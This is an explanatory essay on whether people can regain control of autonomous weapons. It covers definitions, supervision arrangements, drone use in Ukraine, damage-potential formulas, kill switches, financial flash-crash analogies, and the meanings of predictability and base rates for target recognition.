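# Regaining Human Control of Autonomous Weapons: Predictability, Transparency, Operator Training and Testing

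## Autonomous weapons and the argument that people can take back control

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action from a human operator. People still design it, decide to use it and choose where and when to switch it on, but nobody picks the particular truck, radar or soldier it strikes. This definition follows the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that sets United States policy. A U.S. Senate bill from Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026), uses nearly the same one. Governments have not agreed on an international definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's briefing *Defense Primer* (2026).

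Militaries want such weapons largely because an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that depends on a pilot is of little use without that link. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls the link the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

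The obvious fear about an autonomous weapon is that it will attack the wrong targets and keep going. A common answer is that people can regain control by noticing that the weapon is failing and stopping or correcting it before the harm becomes catastrophic. This answer combines several claims, any of which can be false even if the others are true.

### From sensing to attack

An autonomous weapon has a sensor, such as a camera, a radar or a receiver tuned to enemy radar signals. Software searches the sensor's output for anything that matches a stored description of a target. When it finds a match, it tracks the object by repeatedly estimating its position and direction of travel. It may also check limits that operators set beforehand, such as a permitted area or time window. Then it steers the munition or fires the gun.

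A weapon can do much of this automatically without being autonomous in the sense used here. With a remotely piloted drone, a person watches the video, finds the target and flies the drone at it. A "fire and forget" missile steers itself, but towards a target a person chose before launch. The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that flies at one chosen ship is therefore semi-autonomous, while one that attacks any ship of a given class within a stretch of sea is autonomous, even if they carry identical sensors and software.

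Software that only proposes targets differs from an autonomous weapon because a person decides what to attack. It combines drone video, satellite images and other reports into a list or a map. CSIS analysts argue that software which assigns targets and directs many drones at once will soon be able to select and attack without an operator, and that the definition of an autonomous weapon should then cover the software as well as the drone. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research raised a similar doubt a decade earlier in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), warning that a definition that starts at launch may miss failures in the software that advised on the target.

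### Three arrangements of human involvement

People can relate to a weapon of this kind in three ways. The descriptions below follow Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), written for the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank.

- A person approves each attack. The machine does its part of the task, then stops and waits. The usual label is "human in the loop".
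- A person supervises and can halt the weapon. The machine goes on selecting and attacking unless somebody intervenes. The label is "human on the loop".
- Nobody can intervene. The machine runs until it finishes or exhausts itself, and people learn afterwards what it did. The label is "human out of the loop".

Scharre's example of the last arrangement is a household thermostat while the owner is away. The owner finds out whether it worked only after coming home. If thethermostat is connected to the web, an owner who checks it from a phone is supervising it. The arrangement therefore depends on the connection and on whether someone is paying attention, as well as on the device. A drone can take off under supervision and become unsupervised in mid-flight when jamming cuts the link.

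The labels cause some confusion. The Congressional Research Service reserves "lethal autonomous weapon" for systems with nobody in or on the loop, which excludes supervised weapons. The directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous because they can select and attack targets with no further input, and that definition is more useful when the subject is whether supervision works. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, argues that the Pentagon should drop the labels because whether a person is in or on the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but on the loop if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The labels also set no minimum for what the person must contribute. Scharre concedes part of this point, saying that approval counts as control only if the person has enough information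 to make a real decision.

### What armed forces have in use

Weapons that select their own targets have existed for decades. The Phalanx gun, in service on US warships since 1980, uses its own radar to detect and track incoming missiles and can fire without a further command, while the crew watches and can stop it. Missiles arrive too fast for a sailor to approve each burst. Very few harmless objects fly at a warship at that speed, so the target is also unusually easy to describe.

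Scharre draws a cleaner comparison between two weapons that home in on radar emissions. He classes the American HARM missile, which is fired at an enemy radar, as semi-autonomous. The Israeli Harpy circles over a wide area until a suitable radar switches on, then dives into it. The person who launches the Harpy chooses a region and a type of target. It is an autonomous weapon, and nobody supervises it once it is in the air.

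The major change of 2025 and 2026 was the spread in Ukraine of drones that use AI targeting in the last phase of flight. Small short-range attack drones were the first to get it on a large scale, in 2025, and medium-range fixed-wing drones followed in 2026, according to the newsletter Trench Art. Ukraine's defence ministry says in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) that in its long-range strikes, an operator flies the drone to a designated area, and onboard computers and optical sensors then take over navigation and targeting for the final approach.

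In a 2025 strike described in a *New York Times* report by C.J. Chivers, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, a Ukrainian pilot released a Bumblebee drone to attack a building sheltering Russian soldiers. After losing its signal on the way down, the drone corrected its own heading and speed, hit an outer wall and exploded. The Bumblebee was semi-autonomous because people had chosen the building, but nobody could have called it off during the last part of the attack. Whether people choose the target is therefore a separate question from whether they can stop the attack.

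Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornet munitions in about three months, according to a defence source cited in Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026). A loitering munition is a drone that can search or wait over an area before it dives on a target. The Hornet has a range of more than 200 km and an optical system that can detect, track and attack targets by itself, and most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. The source did not explain how often a person confirmed the target, so it is unclear in how many of these strikes the Hornet met the definition of an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that Ukrainian systems typically did not carry out the whole process of finding, selecting and attacking targets on their own.

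Russia's V2U drone is likely a fully autonomous system in combat use, and Russia has kept refining it despite civilian casualties, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, which draws on Ukrainian examinations of intercepted drones. CSIS analysts have also written that no country has fielded "true end-to-end" autonomy, though the V2U comes closest. The two judgements are compatible because the analysts use "end-to-end" to mean that a drone takes a goal and works out the route, the search and the method of attack. An autonomous weapon needs only to select and attack targets, which the much simpler Harpy already does.

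A report emerged in June 2026 that ten Ukrainian drones had cut their own communications near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed them with no human part in the decision. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to a single source, the drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Ukraine has not confirmed it and officially maintains that it fields no such weapons. The report is weak evidence because it relies on one person who works in the industry, though the Hornet and V2U accounts make it technically believable.

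### How a learned system gets its behaviour

Engineers wrote the rules for weapons such as the Phalanx. A rule might classify an object as a threat if it is approaching faster than a set speed on a course that will hit the ship. Other engineers can read that rule, argue about it and change the speed threshold.

Nobody knows how to write rules for recognising a half-hidden vehicle in shaky video. Images of the same tank from above in snow and from the side in a tree line have almost no pixels in common. Developers therefore use learned systems, which are software produced by fitting a model, usually a neural network, to data.

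A neural network is a long series of calculations. It receives an image as a grid of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the products, applies another simple operation and passes the results on. The last layer produces a score for each category, for example 0.93 for "tank" and 0.04 for "truck". Before training, the weights are random, so the scores are meaningless.

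Training sets the network's weights. Developers collect many images and label each with the right answer. A program runs an image through the network, measures how far the scores are from the label, and calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error. It then adjusts each weight *w* a little in the better direction, to *w* − η × ∂E/∂*w*, where E is the error, ∂E/∂*w* is the rate at which the error changes with that weight, and η is a small step size. After a very large number of these steps, the scores match most of the labels. If they also match on images held back from training, the developers can load the network onto the weapon.

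The Ukrainian P1-Sun Long is a drone that intercepts other drones. Its developers fitted the guidance system with more than 10,000 videos of earlier interceptions, according to StrategyPage's *Air Weapons*. The interceptor now often detects an incoming drone before the operator does. The operator then clicks on a rectangle around the target, and the interceptor flies to it.

No one in this process writes down what a tank looks like. The developers end up with a file of numbers, called weights, often many millions of them, and no single weight represents a turret or a gun barrel. The developers can inspect every weight and still be unable to state the rule that the weights together produce. Nothing in the procedure forces the network to rely on features that a person would use, so if most of the tanks in the images stand on churned mud, the mud may contribute to the score.

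Scharre cites a 2015 demonstration by the researchers Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune. They produced images that looked to people like static or wavy lines, but that networks otherwise good at recognising objects identified as animals and other things with more than 99.6% confidence. Networks have improved greatly since then. Scharre's point was less about the error rate than about the kind of error, because no person would make that mistake or therefore think to guard against it.

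The recent growth in autonomous weapons has come from learned systems. Some autonomous weapons don't use them, though, and a weapon that a person fully controls can also contain a learned system.

### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three basic duties on people who plan and carry out attacks, whatever weapon they use. The duty of distinction requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objects. They may not target civilians unless those civilians take a direct part in the fighting, and a related rule protects soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. The duty of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and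 to choose methods that spare civilians. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

Some of these duties are harder to hand to a machine than others. A network can score how likely an object is to be a tank, but proportionality requires weighing the expected harm to a village against the military value of destroying that tank, which may change within a day. According to the commentary in Small Wars Journal, all three assessments need human judgment. The duty to cancel or suspend an attack is the most relevant to regaining control, because a commander who cannot reach the weapon after launch has to take every precaution beforehand.

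### The argument in five premises

A failure here means any behaviour that departs from what the operators intended, whether or not a part has broken. Jamming, decoys, a software error or an unexpected situation can cause one. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes January 2024 footage of a Russian Lancet-3 drone that locked onto an armoured vehicle, swerved at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. No bystanders are known to have been harmed. An unintended engagement occurs when a failure leads to an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack.

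Scharre breaks effective control over an autonomous system into two abilities: predicting what it will do, including where it will fail, and correcting it when it does fail. Spelled out in full, the case for relying on people to regain control has five premises:

1. There is time to intervene, and a means of doing so.
2. People can foresee where the weapon will fail.
3. They can see that it is failing.
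4. They have the operator training, and the practical ability, to act.
5. Evidence gathered before use shows that premises 1 to 4 hold.

If all five premises are true, a failure should not grow into a catastrophe. Suppose that a unit sends twenty loitering munitions over farmland to attack armoured vehicles, with one operator supervising, and the network begins to give combine harvesters high scores as armour. Premise 1 requires a working link to the munitions and enough seconds between selection and impact for the operator to act. The number of seconds partly determines the damage potential, which is the harm that the munitions can do before the operator can correct them. If someone had known that harvesters were a weak spot (premise 2), the unit could have waited until after the harvest or told the operator what to look for. Premise 3 fails if the screen shows only a box marked "armour",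 and premise 4 fails if the operator hesitates over the halt procedure or lacks the authority to use it. The unit also needs to know all this before the first launch (premise 5), because otherwise it will find out only after the munitions have hit harvesters.

Some weapons, such as the Harpy, fail premise 1 by design. Their defenders need a different argument, based on foresight and tight limits. Scharre thinks autonomous weapons could be used lawfully against military vehicles, or undersea, where no civilians are present, if their operation is restricted enough in time and space. People can correct such a weapon only between missions.

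The Department of Defense is among those who rely on some version of the five-premise argument. It defines a supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operators can end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", and it asks for clear feedback on the system's status, operator training and realistic testing. According to CSIS analysts, a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 also requires that people be able to monitor military AI systems and take corrective action. Several states at the Geneva talks on these weapons want a binding rule on "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). US policy does not always rely on the argument, however. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that the required human judgment can consist of assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that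 then operates by itself. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the department's directive does not say what an "appropriate" level of judgment is or who determines it. UNIDIR doubts that teams of people and machines alone can prevent unintended harm, since more autonomy can leave the human partner with more work and a poorer understanding of what the system is doing. Scharre values the person as a fail-safe who can limit the damage, but expects that complex systems will sometimes fail whatever their designers do, and that a fast weapon may do great harm before anyone reacts. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organisations have called for a ban, with operational risk among their reasons.

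## How much harm can occur before a person can intervene

An autonomous weapon's damage potential is the harm it could do from the time it starts to fail until someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition. This depends on how quickly the weapon does harm and how long it continues. It doesn't depend on the chance of failure, so a weapon that almost never fails can still have a very high damage potential.

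Scharre names six things that determine it:

- The hazard of the task, which depends on the warhead, the type of target and the surroundings. A weapon with 2,000-pound bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that attacks people endangers civilians more than one that attacks only radars.
- The delay between the start of a failure and its correction.
- The speed at which the weapon can attack one target after another.
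- The ammunition it carries.
- Its reach.
- The number of identical weapons in use at the same time, since they probably share any software flaw.

Scharre compares four weapons that hunt radars, two real and two hypothetical. In his comparison, all four have the same sensor and software, and the same flaw makes them mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person chose, so it can hit a wrong object only if one lies in its field of view during that time. The Harpy searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it has far more chances to find a wrong object, though it too can attack only once. Its operators can stop launching more, but may be unable to recall those already in the air. A reusable drone that sends a picture to an operator and waits for approval might hit one wrong object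 before the operator stops approving attacks. Without the approval step, the same drone could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and keep firing until it had no missiles left.

The flaw is the same in all four cases, but the harm differs because some of the weapons can do much more than others between one human decision and the next.

### The parts of the delay

Stopping a weapon takes five steps. Someone has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide to stop the weapon and send the order, and then the weapon has to stop.

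Diagnosis can take much longer than the other steps. Scharre recounts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where automatic safety systems and the staff reacted within 13 seconds. But the staff needed eight minutes to discover that one cooling valve was closed, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open. When an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, the astronauts heard the bang, but they and ground control took 17 minutes to find the cause. Poor displays, heavy workload and misplaced trust in the machine can lengthen these steps.

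An operator can sometimes stop the weapon on suspicion, without first diagnosing the problem. But the operator will then sometimes stop a weapon that was working properly, possibly in the middle of a battle. Stopping the weapon can also take longer than it seems, because a drone may respond to a halt order at once while the missile it released two seconds earlier keeps flying.

### A worked example

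The numbers in this example are illustrative and describe no real weapon. A drone carries M munitions and starts attacking wrong objects, one every t seconds. T is the total delay, in seconds, from the first wrong attack until the drone stops. The number of wrong attacks, N, is

N = min(M, 1 + ⌊T/t⌋)

The 1 is the first wrong attack, when the delay begins. The brackets mean "round down", so ⌊T/t⌋ is the number of further attacks that fit into the delay. The minimum is there because the drone can't fire more munitions than it has.

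Suppose the operator takes 20 seconds to notice the failure, 14 to diagnose it and 5 to decide what to do, and that sending the order and stopping the drone take another 5. The total delay T is 44 seconds. If the drone carries six munitions and attacks every 5 seconds, the formula gives 1 + 8 = 9 attacks, so the drone uses all six munitions. It uses the sixth 25 seconds after the first, while the operator is still diagnosing the failure. If the drone attacks every ten minutes instead, the operator stops it after the first attack.

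The operator is equally quick in both cases. In the fast one, skipping the diagnosis would cut the delay to 30 seconds, but it would have to be under 25 seconds to keep even one munition from being used. Slowing the drone or loading fewer munitions would help more, although both would make the drone less useful as a weapon.

The formula also assumes that nobody notices anything before the first wrong attack. If the operator's screen shows each target some seconds before impact, the operator gains that much time to intervene, and with enough warning could prevent even the first attack. Without warning, N is at least one, and a single attack can do serious harm. *The AI drone that killed on its own* (Staples, 2026), drawing on *New York Times* reporting, reports that on 6 July 2026 a Russian drone sent against a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia missed the propane tanks it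 was attacking, hit a wall and killed three people sheltering nearby. Investigators found no antenna in the wreckage, so no halt order could have reached the drone. Its damage potential was limited only because it could explode just once.

### The same flaw in every copy

Fifty copies of the six-munition drone, all with the same flaw, could make 300 wrong attacks, but only if they all encountered whatever triggers the flaw at about the same time. If the failures were spread over a day, the first failure would serve as a warning, and a single order to the whole fleet might prevent most of the harm.

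Simultaneous failure is quite possible, though. Scharre cites eight F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testing had not revealed what the crossing would do to the software. An enemy may also look for a way to trigger such a failure. A decoy that fools one drone will probably fool the others, and the enemy can wait to use it until many are in the air.

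Cheap hardware makes large fleets easier to build. Staples puts the price of the small Nvidia computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone at a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets, according to *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026). A single loitering munition seems fairly safe because it can attack only once, but if munitions are used on the scale of Ukraine's Hornet, a flaw shared by every copy could do far more harm than one drone with a full load of missiles.

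### What can stop a weapon

The most obvious way to intervene is a halt order, sometimes called a kill switch. According to Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, it works only if the communications link works and the weapon's software still responds to commands. The software may stop responding if it crashes or an enemy hacks the weapon. When US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, their crews could at least walk up to the equipment and disable it, but nobody can do that with a drone 200 km away.

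Other mechanisms need no link. A self-destruct device blows up the munition under set conditions, such as when a timer runs out. A self-deactivating munition becomes unable to explode, for example because its battery has run down. The self-destruct explosion may happen above people, and a deactivated munition leaves explosives on the ground. Neither mechanism detects that the weapon has chosen the wrong target, so a drone that mistakes combine harvesters for armoured vehicles will keep attacking them until its timer runs out.

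Operators can also set limits before launch. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) recommend restricting a weapon's types of target, tasks and effects, as well as where and for how long it operates. They would combine these limits with human supervision, the ability to deactivate the weapon, and control of the surroundings, such as using it only where no civilians are present. They argue that such measures make the user less uncertain about the weapon's effects. Limits set before launch reduce this uncertainty even if nobody can reach the weapon later.

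Limits on duration and on the number of attacks fit directly into the formula. If K is the most attacks the drone may make without fresh permission, and D is the number of seconds left on its time limit when the failure begins, then

N = min(M, K, 1 + ⌊min(T, D)/t⌋)

With K = 2, the fast drone makes two wrong attacks instead of six, and fifty copies make at most 100 instead of 300. The operator can release more munitions after checking the results of the first two. This restores some of the protection of individual approval without requiring a person to approve every attack.

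Limits on area and target type instead restrict where the harm falls and on what. An area limit may restrict very little inside the area. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) quotes Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the source of the unconfirmed Chasiv Yar report, as saying of drones launched into a selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Such a limit protects people outside the area, but it protects those inside only if the operators were right that no civilians were there and nobody has walked in since. It also requires the drone to estimate its own position accurately, which jamming of satellite navigation can prevent. Limits on target type have a more basic weakness, because a rule to attack only tanks does not protect a harvester that the software mistakes for a tank.

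A separate component can enforce many of these limits automatically, but armed forces largely decide for themselves which to set. In November 2026, a review conference of the UN convention that covers these weapons failed to start treaty negotiations. Governments agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and its content and legal status are still undecided (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*).

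### When the radio link fails

A halt order depends on a radio link that an enemy will try to jam, so designers have to choose what the weapon does when it loses contact.

If a drone stops attacking when it loses contact with its operators, an enemy can disable it by jamming, and it has little advantage over a remotely piloted drone. If it continues, nobody can stop it while the enemy is interfering. The delay T then lasts until the mission ends, and only the drone's ammunition and preset limits restrict the number of wrong attacks. The operators also lose their view of what is happening, so they may be unable to tell whether the drone is working correctly, has been shot down or is attacking a village.

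A weapon that loses contact with its operator can finish an attack that a person has already approved but start no new ones. It can fly home or circle until contact returns, though it uses fuel and is exposed to enemy fire while it does so. It can also continue for a fixed number of minutes after the last contact. Designers can also make the link less demanding. Scharre's hypothetical drone with an approval step sends its operator target data and perhaps an image, which takes relatively little bandwidth, and the operator could sit in a nearby aircraft and use a short-range link. All of these measures make jamming less useful to the enemy, but designers must still decide what the weapon does without contact, because a determined enemy may still cut the link.

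The sensible default therefore depends on how much damage the weapon could do. There is a reasonable case for letting a munition with one small warhead continue over open sea. The case is much weaker for Scharre's example of a platform with high damage potential, an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs. A weapon that stops responding can cause trouble even if it holds its fire. Scharre, crediting John Borrie, compares it to a mad guard dog and to an accidental minefield, since troops may have to keep out of the area it covers.

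### When automated systems react to each other

So far, the speed of events has depended on the failing weapon alone. When automated systems respond to one another, events can move too fast for the people in charge of any of them to follow. Two well-documented cases come from financial markets.

On 6 May 2010 an automated program began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. Its owner had set it to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. Other automated traders bought some of the contracts and rapidly resold them, often to each other. These resales counted as trading volume, so the program could sell faster as conditions got worse. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes official findings that the program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile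 Exchange then paused trading in the contracts for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed, and the contracts had nearly regained their earlier price within 23 minutes.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the most active automated traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell, so a collapse of this kind can happen without any program malfunctioning or behaving unusually. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the original selling program kept selling for more than five minutes after the pause, by which time prices were rising.

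In the second case, on 1 August 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost control of the software that sent its orders to US stock exchanges. A technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the eighth, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Old code on the eighth server became active again, but its check on whether a customer's order was complete no longer worked, so it kept sending more orders. From 212 customer orders it produced over 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute the software ran.

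Every part of the delay went badly:

- **Noticing.** The company's systems sent staff 97 e-mails about the error before the market opened, the first of them about an hour and a half earlier. Nobody acted on them. Senior staff did see large positions building up at the opening.
- **Diagnosing.** The positions appeared in an account that mixed trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. The monitoring tool also lagged when trading was heavy.
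- **Deciding.** Knight had no procedure for halting the software. Its technicians looked for the fault while the orders kept going out.
- **Stopping.** In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. This activated the old code there too.

Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. An area or ammunition limit that exists only in the instructions given to a weapon's operators would be just as ineffective once they had lost control of the weapon.

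Defense One's essay extends the comparison to war, warning of a possible "flash war" in which autonomous systems malfunction and escalate a conflict that nobody intended. It proposes "human circuit breakers" to halt them. Scharre's hypothetical radar-hunting drone could start such a war. In a crisis, a government might send it to patrol near a rival's border, where it could attack a radar that would be a legitimate target in wartime but that nobody wanted to hit during the crisis. If the rival's automated defences fired back, several exchanges of fire might take place before either government knew about the first.

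The market cases support the concern about speed better than they support the proposed remedy of using people as circuit breakers. An automatic five-second pause halted the fall in the 2010 crash, and five seconds is far too short for people to work out what is going on. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, an advisory committee later concluded that the pause had worked well but might be too short if major news broke. People could act as circuit breakers for weapons only if automatic limits first slowed events to a pace they could follow.

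The comparison with markets may also have limits. An exchange can pause trading for everyone, but no authority can pause two opposing armies, and a side that halts its own weapons has no assurance that the other will do the same. Markets can also undo some of the damage, as when exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades after the 2010 crash, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. Nobody can reverse a missile strike. However, weapons are slower than trading software. A drone has to fly to its target and eventually runs out of munitions, whereas Knight's software could send orders for as long as the market was open. A conflict would therefore probably escalate over minutes or hours, with fewer separate actions than in a market crash but much worse consequences from each.

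### Human error and tasks that leave no time

A supporter of autonomous weapons can reply that people also attack the wrong targets. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) is by a former US Army Ranger who fought in Afghanistan, where one battle in 2009 lasted 27 hours. Exhaustion and darkness do not affect a machine the way they affect people, although Ramos still argues for human judgment. People can also err by holding their fire. According to *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024), preliminary reports suggested that the defenders of the Tower 22 base may have mistaken the drone that killed US troops there in January 2024 for an American one returning home.

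Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than a weapon under human control, but he argues that identical machines make the same mistake, while people tend to make different ones. Suppose, for illustration, that fifty human crews each have a one-in-fifty chance of making one wrong attack during a mission. On average there will be one wrong attack per mission, and if the crews err independently, the chance that all fifty do so at once is practically zero. If the fifty drones from the earlier example replace the crews, and their shared flaw appears in only one mission out of a thousand, the average falls to 0.3 wrong attacks per mission, but the drones make 300 wrong attacks in the mission where the flaw appears.

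One could reasonably prefer the drones to limit the total number of civilians killed over a long war, or the crews to reduce the risk of 300 wrong attacks in one afternoon, which could start a larger war. But human crews can also fail together if they all work from the same faulty intelligence, so the difference is smaller than these figures show.

The other reply concerns speed, which is why supervised defensive weapons such as the Phalanx exist. At least 30 countries have such systems, according to Defense One. In another illustrative example, a ship detects a missile 15 km away, flying at 300 metres a second, that will hit in 50 seconds. If the crew needed 44 seconds to approve a shot, the ship would have six seconds left to fire, with the missile only 1.8 km away. The crew could not approve each shot in time against several missiles at once.

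In this setting, requiring human approval can cause more deaths than it prevents. A supervising crew may be unable to prevent a mistaken first shot, but they can still switch the system off before it fires at another aircraft, especially if they are sitting beside it. The argument against requiring approval is much weaker for a drone that searches for vehicles over several hours. Waiting a minute for an operator's approval would sometimes let a target escape, but it would rarely endanger the people who launched the drone.

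## Predictability: foreseeing what the weapon will do and where it will fail

An operator who has time to intervene still needs to know what to watch for. According to Premise 2, people can foresee where the weapon will fail, for example that its network will mistake combine harvesters for armoured vehicles. Whether this is true depends partly on what "predictable" means. Writers on autonomous weapons use the word for at least four properties, and a weapon can have one without the others.

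### Four meanings of "predictable"

- Reliability: how often the system does what its operators intend.
- Consistency: whether the same input always produces the same output.
- Foreseeing each action: whether a person can say in advance what the system will do next.
- Foreseeing effects and limits: whether a person can say in advance what the system might hit, where and when, and in which conditions it will start to perform badly.

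Wallach (2016) points out in *Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* that engineers have traditionally judged mechanical weapons by their reliability. In *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) separates reliability from predictability, which it defines as knowledge of how a weapon will function, and with what effects, in any given circumstances of use. If one artillery shell in ten fails to explode, at random, the shells are unreliable, but a gunner can predict fairly well how many of a hundred will explode.

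Consistency is easy to achieve but is of limited help in predicting what a weapon will do. A neural network with fixed weights performs the same calculations on the same grid of numbers every time. But two photographs of a truck taken a second apart are different grids, so the network may score them differently, and the same image almost never recurs in the field. A network can also make the same error consistently, such as misidentifying harvesters.

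The ICRC distinguishes between predictability in a narrow sense, which is knowing the process by which a system carries out its task, and in a broad sense, which is knowing the outcome. Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, define it as the degree to which one can say what an AI system will do, including both correct and incorrect outcomes. The incorrect outcomes matter most for premise 2, because an operator who can foresee only the successes cannot tell when to step in.

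In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for UNIDIR, Holland Michel (2020) starts from the view that AI should do what people expect, for reasons they can understand. He asks how predictable a military system should be for a given use, and how to assure that predictability. Setting a single level for all weapons would make little sense, because in practice a system can have some of the four properties without the others.

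### A landmine, a radar hunter and a Go program

An anti-personnel landmine is a very simple device that explodes when anything above a certain weight presses on it. A well-made mine does so nearly every time, which makes it reliable, consistent and, in the ICRC's narrow sense, highly predictable. But the soldier who buries it does not know who will step on it or in which year. The ICRC attributes the mine's indiscriminate effects, which led to the 1997 treaty banning it, to unpredictability in this broader sense.

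The ICRC applies the same analysis to munitions that search for radars, such as the Harpy. The user knows which type of radar signal will trigger an attack, but not which radar the munition will hit, where or when, or whether civilians will be nearby. The Harpy's effects are still a good deal easier to foresee than the mine's, because few civilian objects emit the signal of an air defence radar, while a child can weigh enough to set off a mine. The Harpy also searches for hours, whereas a mine can lie in the ground for decades.

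The outcome of a game against a much stronger program is easier to predict than the program's moves. UNIDIR's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* mentions AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned the board game Go without data from human games. Human opponents can expect to lose to such a program, but some of its moves will surprise them, because anyone who could predict every move of a much stronger player could play just as well.

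A Go program can play surprising moves and still win dependably, but it is harder to rely on a weapon in this way, for two reasons. The rules and board of Go never change, so a long record of wins is good evidence about the next game. Also, only the result matters in Go, whereas a weapon that destroys the right tank by an unforeseen method may also destroy the house beside it.

A weapon with a learned recogniser is harder to predict than the mine or the Harpy because nobody can state exactly what triggers it. In *Predictability & understanding technology*, a podcast from the British campaign group Article 36, Minor, Moyes and Sohrabi (2021) argue that users should be able to explain which external conditions will make a weapon apply force, though they need not understand its code. Weight triggers a mine, and a type of signal triggers the Harpy. For a network trained on pictures of tanks,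 Moyes says, users may have no better description of the trigger than "things that look like tanks". The group thinks this might make some forms of machine learning an unacceptable basis for choosing targets.

A defender of learned systems could reply that soldiers can't state their rule for recognising a tank either. Commanders rely on long experience of where soldiers go wrong. They could do the same with a network if they had measured its errors and could use those measurements to predict what would happen on the next mission.

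### Why 99% accuracy can mean 9% correct alarms

The proportion of a recogniser's alarms that are correct depends partly on the base rate, which is how common targets are among the objects that the weapon encounters. If tests show that a recogniser gives the right answer for 99% of targets and 99% of non-targets, an operator therefore can't infer that 99% of its alarms will be correct.

If one vehicle in five on a road near the front is a target, 1,000 vehicles will include 200 targets and 800 other vehicles. The recogniser raises an alarm for 198 of the targets and, wrongly, for 8 of the other vehicles. So 198 of its 206 alarms, or about 96%, are correct.

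If one vehicle in a thousand is a target in a wider region, then 100,000 vehicles include 100 targets. The recogniser raises an alarm for 99 of them, but also for 1% of the 99,900 other vehicles, which adds 999 false alarms. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or about 9%, are correct.

In general, if *s* is the share of targets that raise an alarm, *f* is the share of non-targets that do, and *p* is the base rate, then

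share of alarms that are correct = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The recogniser has the same error rates in both places. But a munition that dives on the first thing that triggers an alarm will probably hit a target if it is searching the road, and a harmless vehicle if it is searching the region. Better recognition of targets would barely help, since even raising *s* to 100% leaves the chance that an alarm in the region comes from a real target at about 9%. To get back to 96%, the developers would have to reduce false alarms from one non-target in 100 to about one in 25,000.

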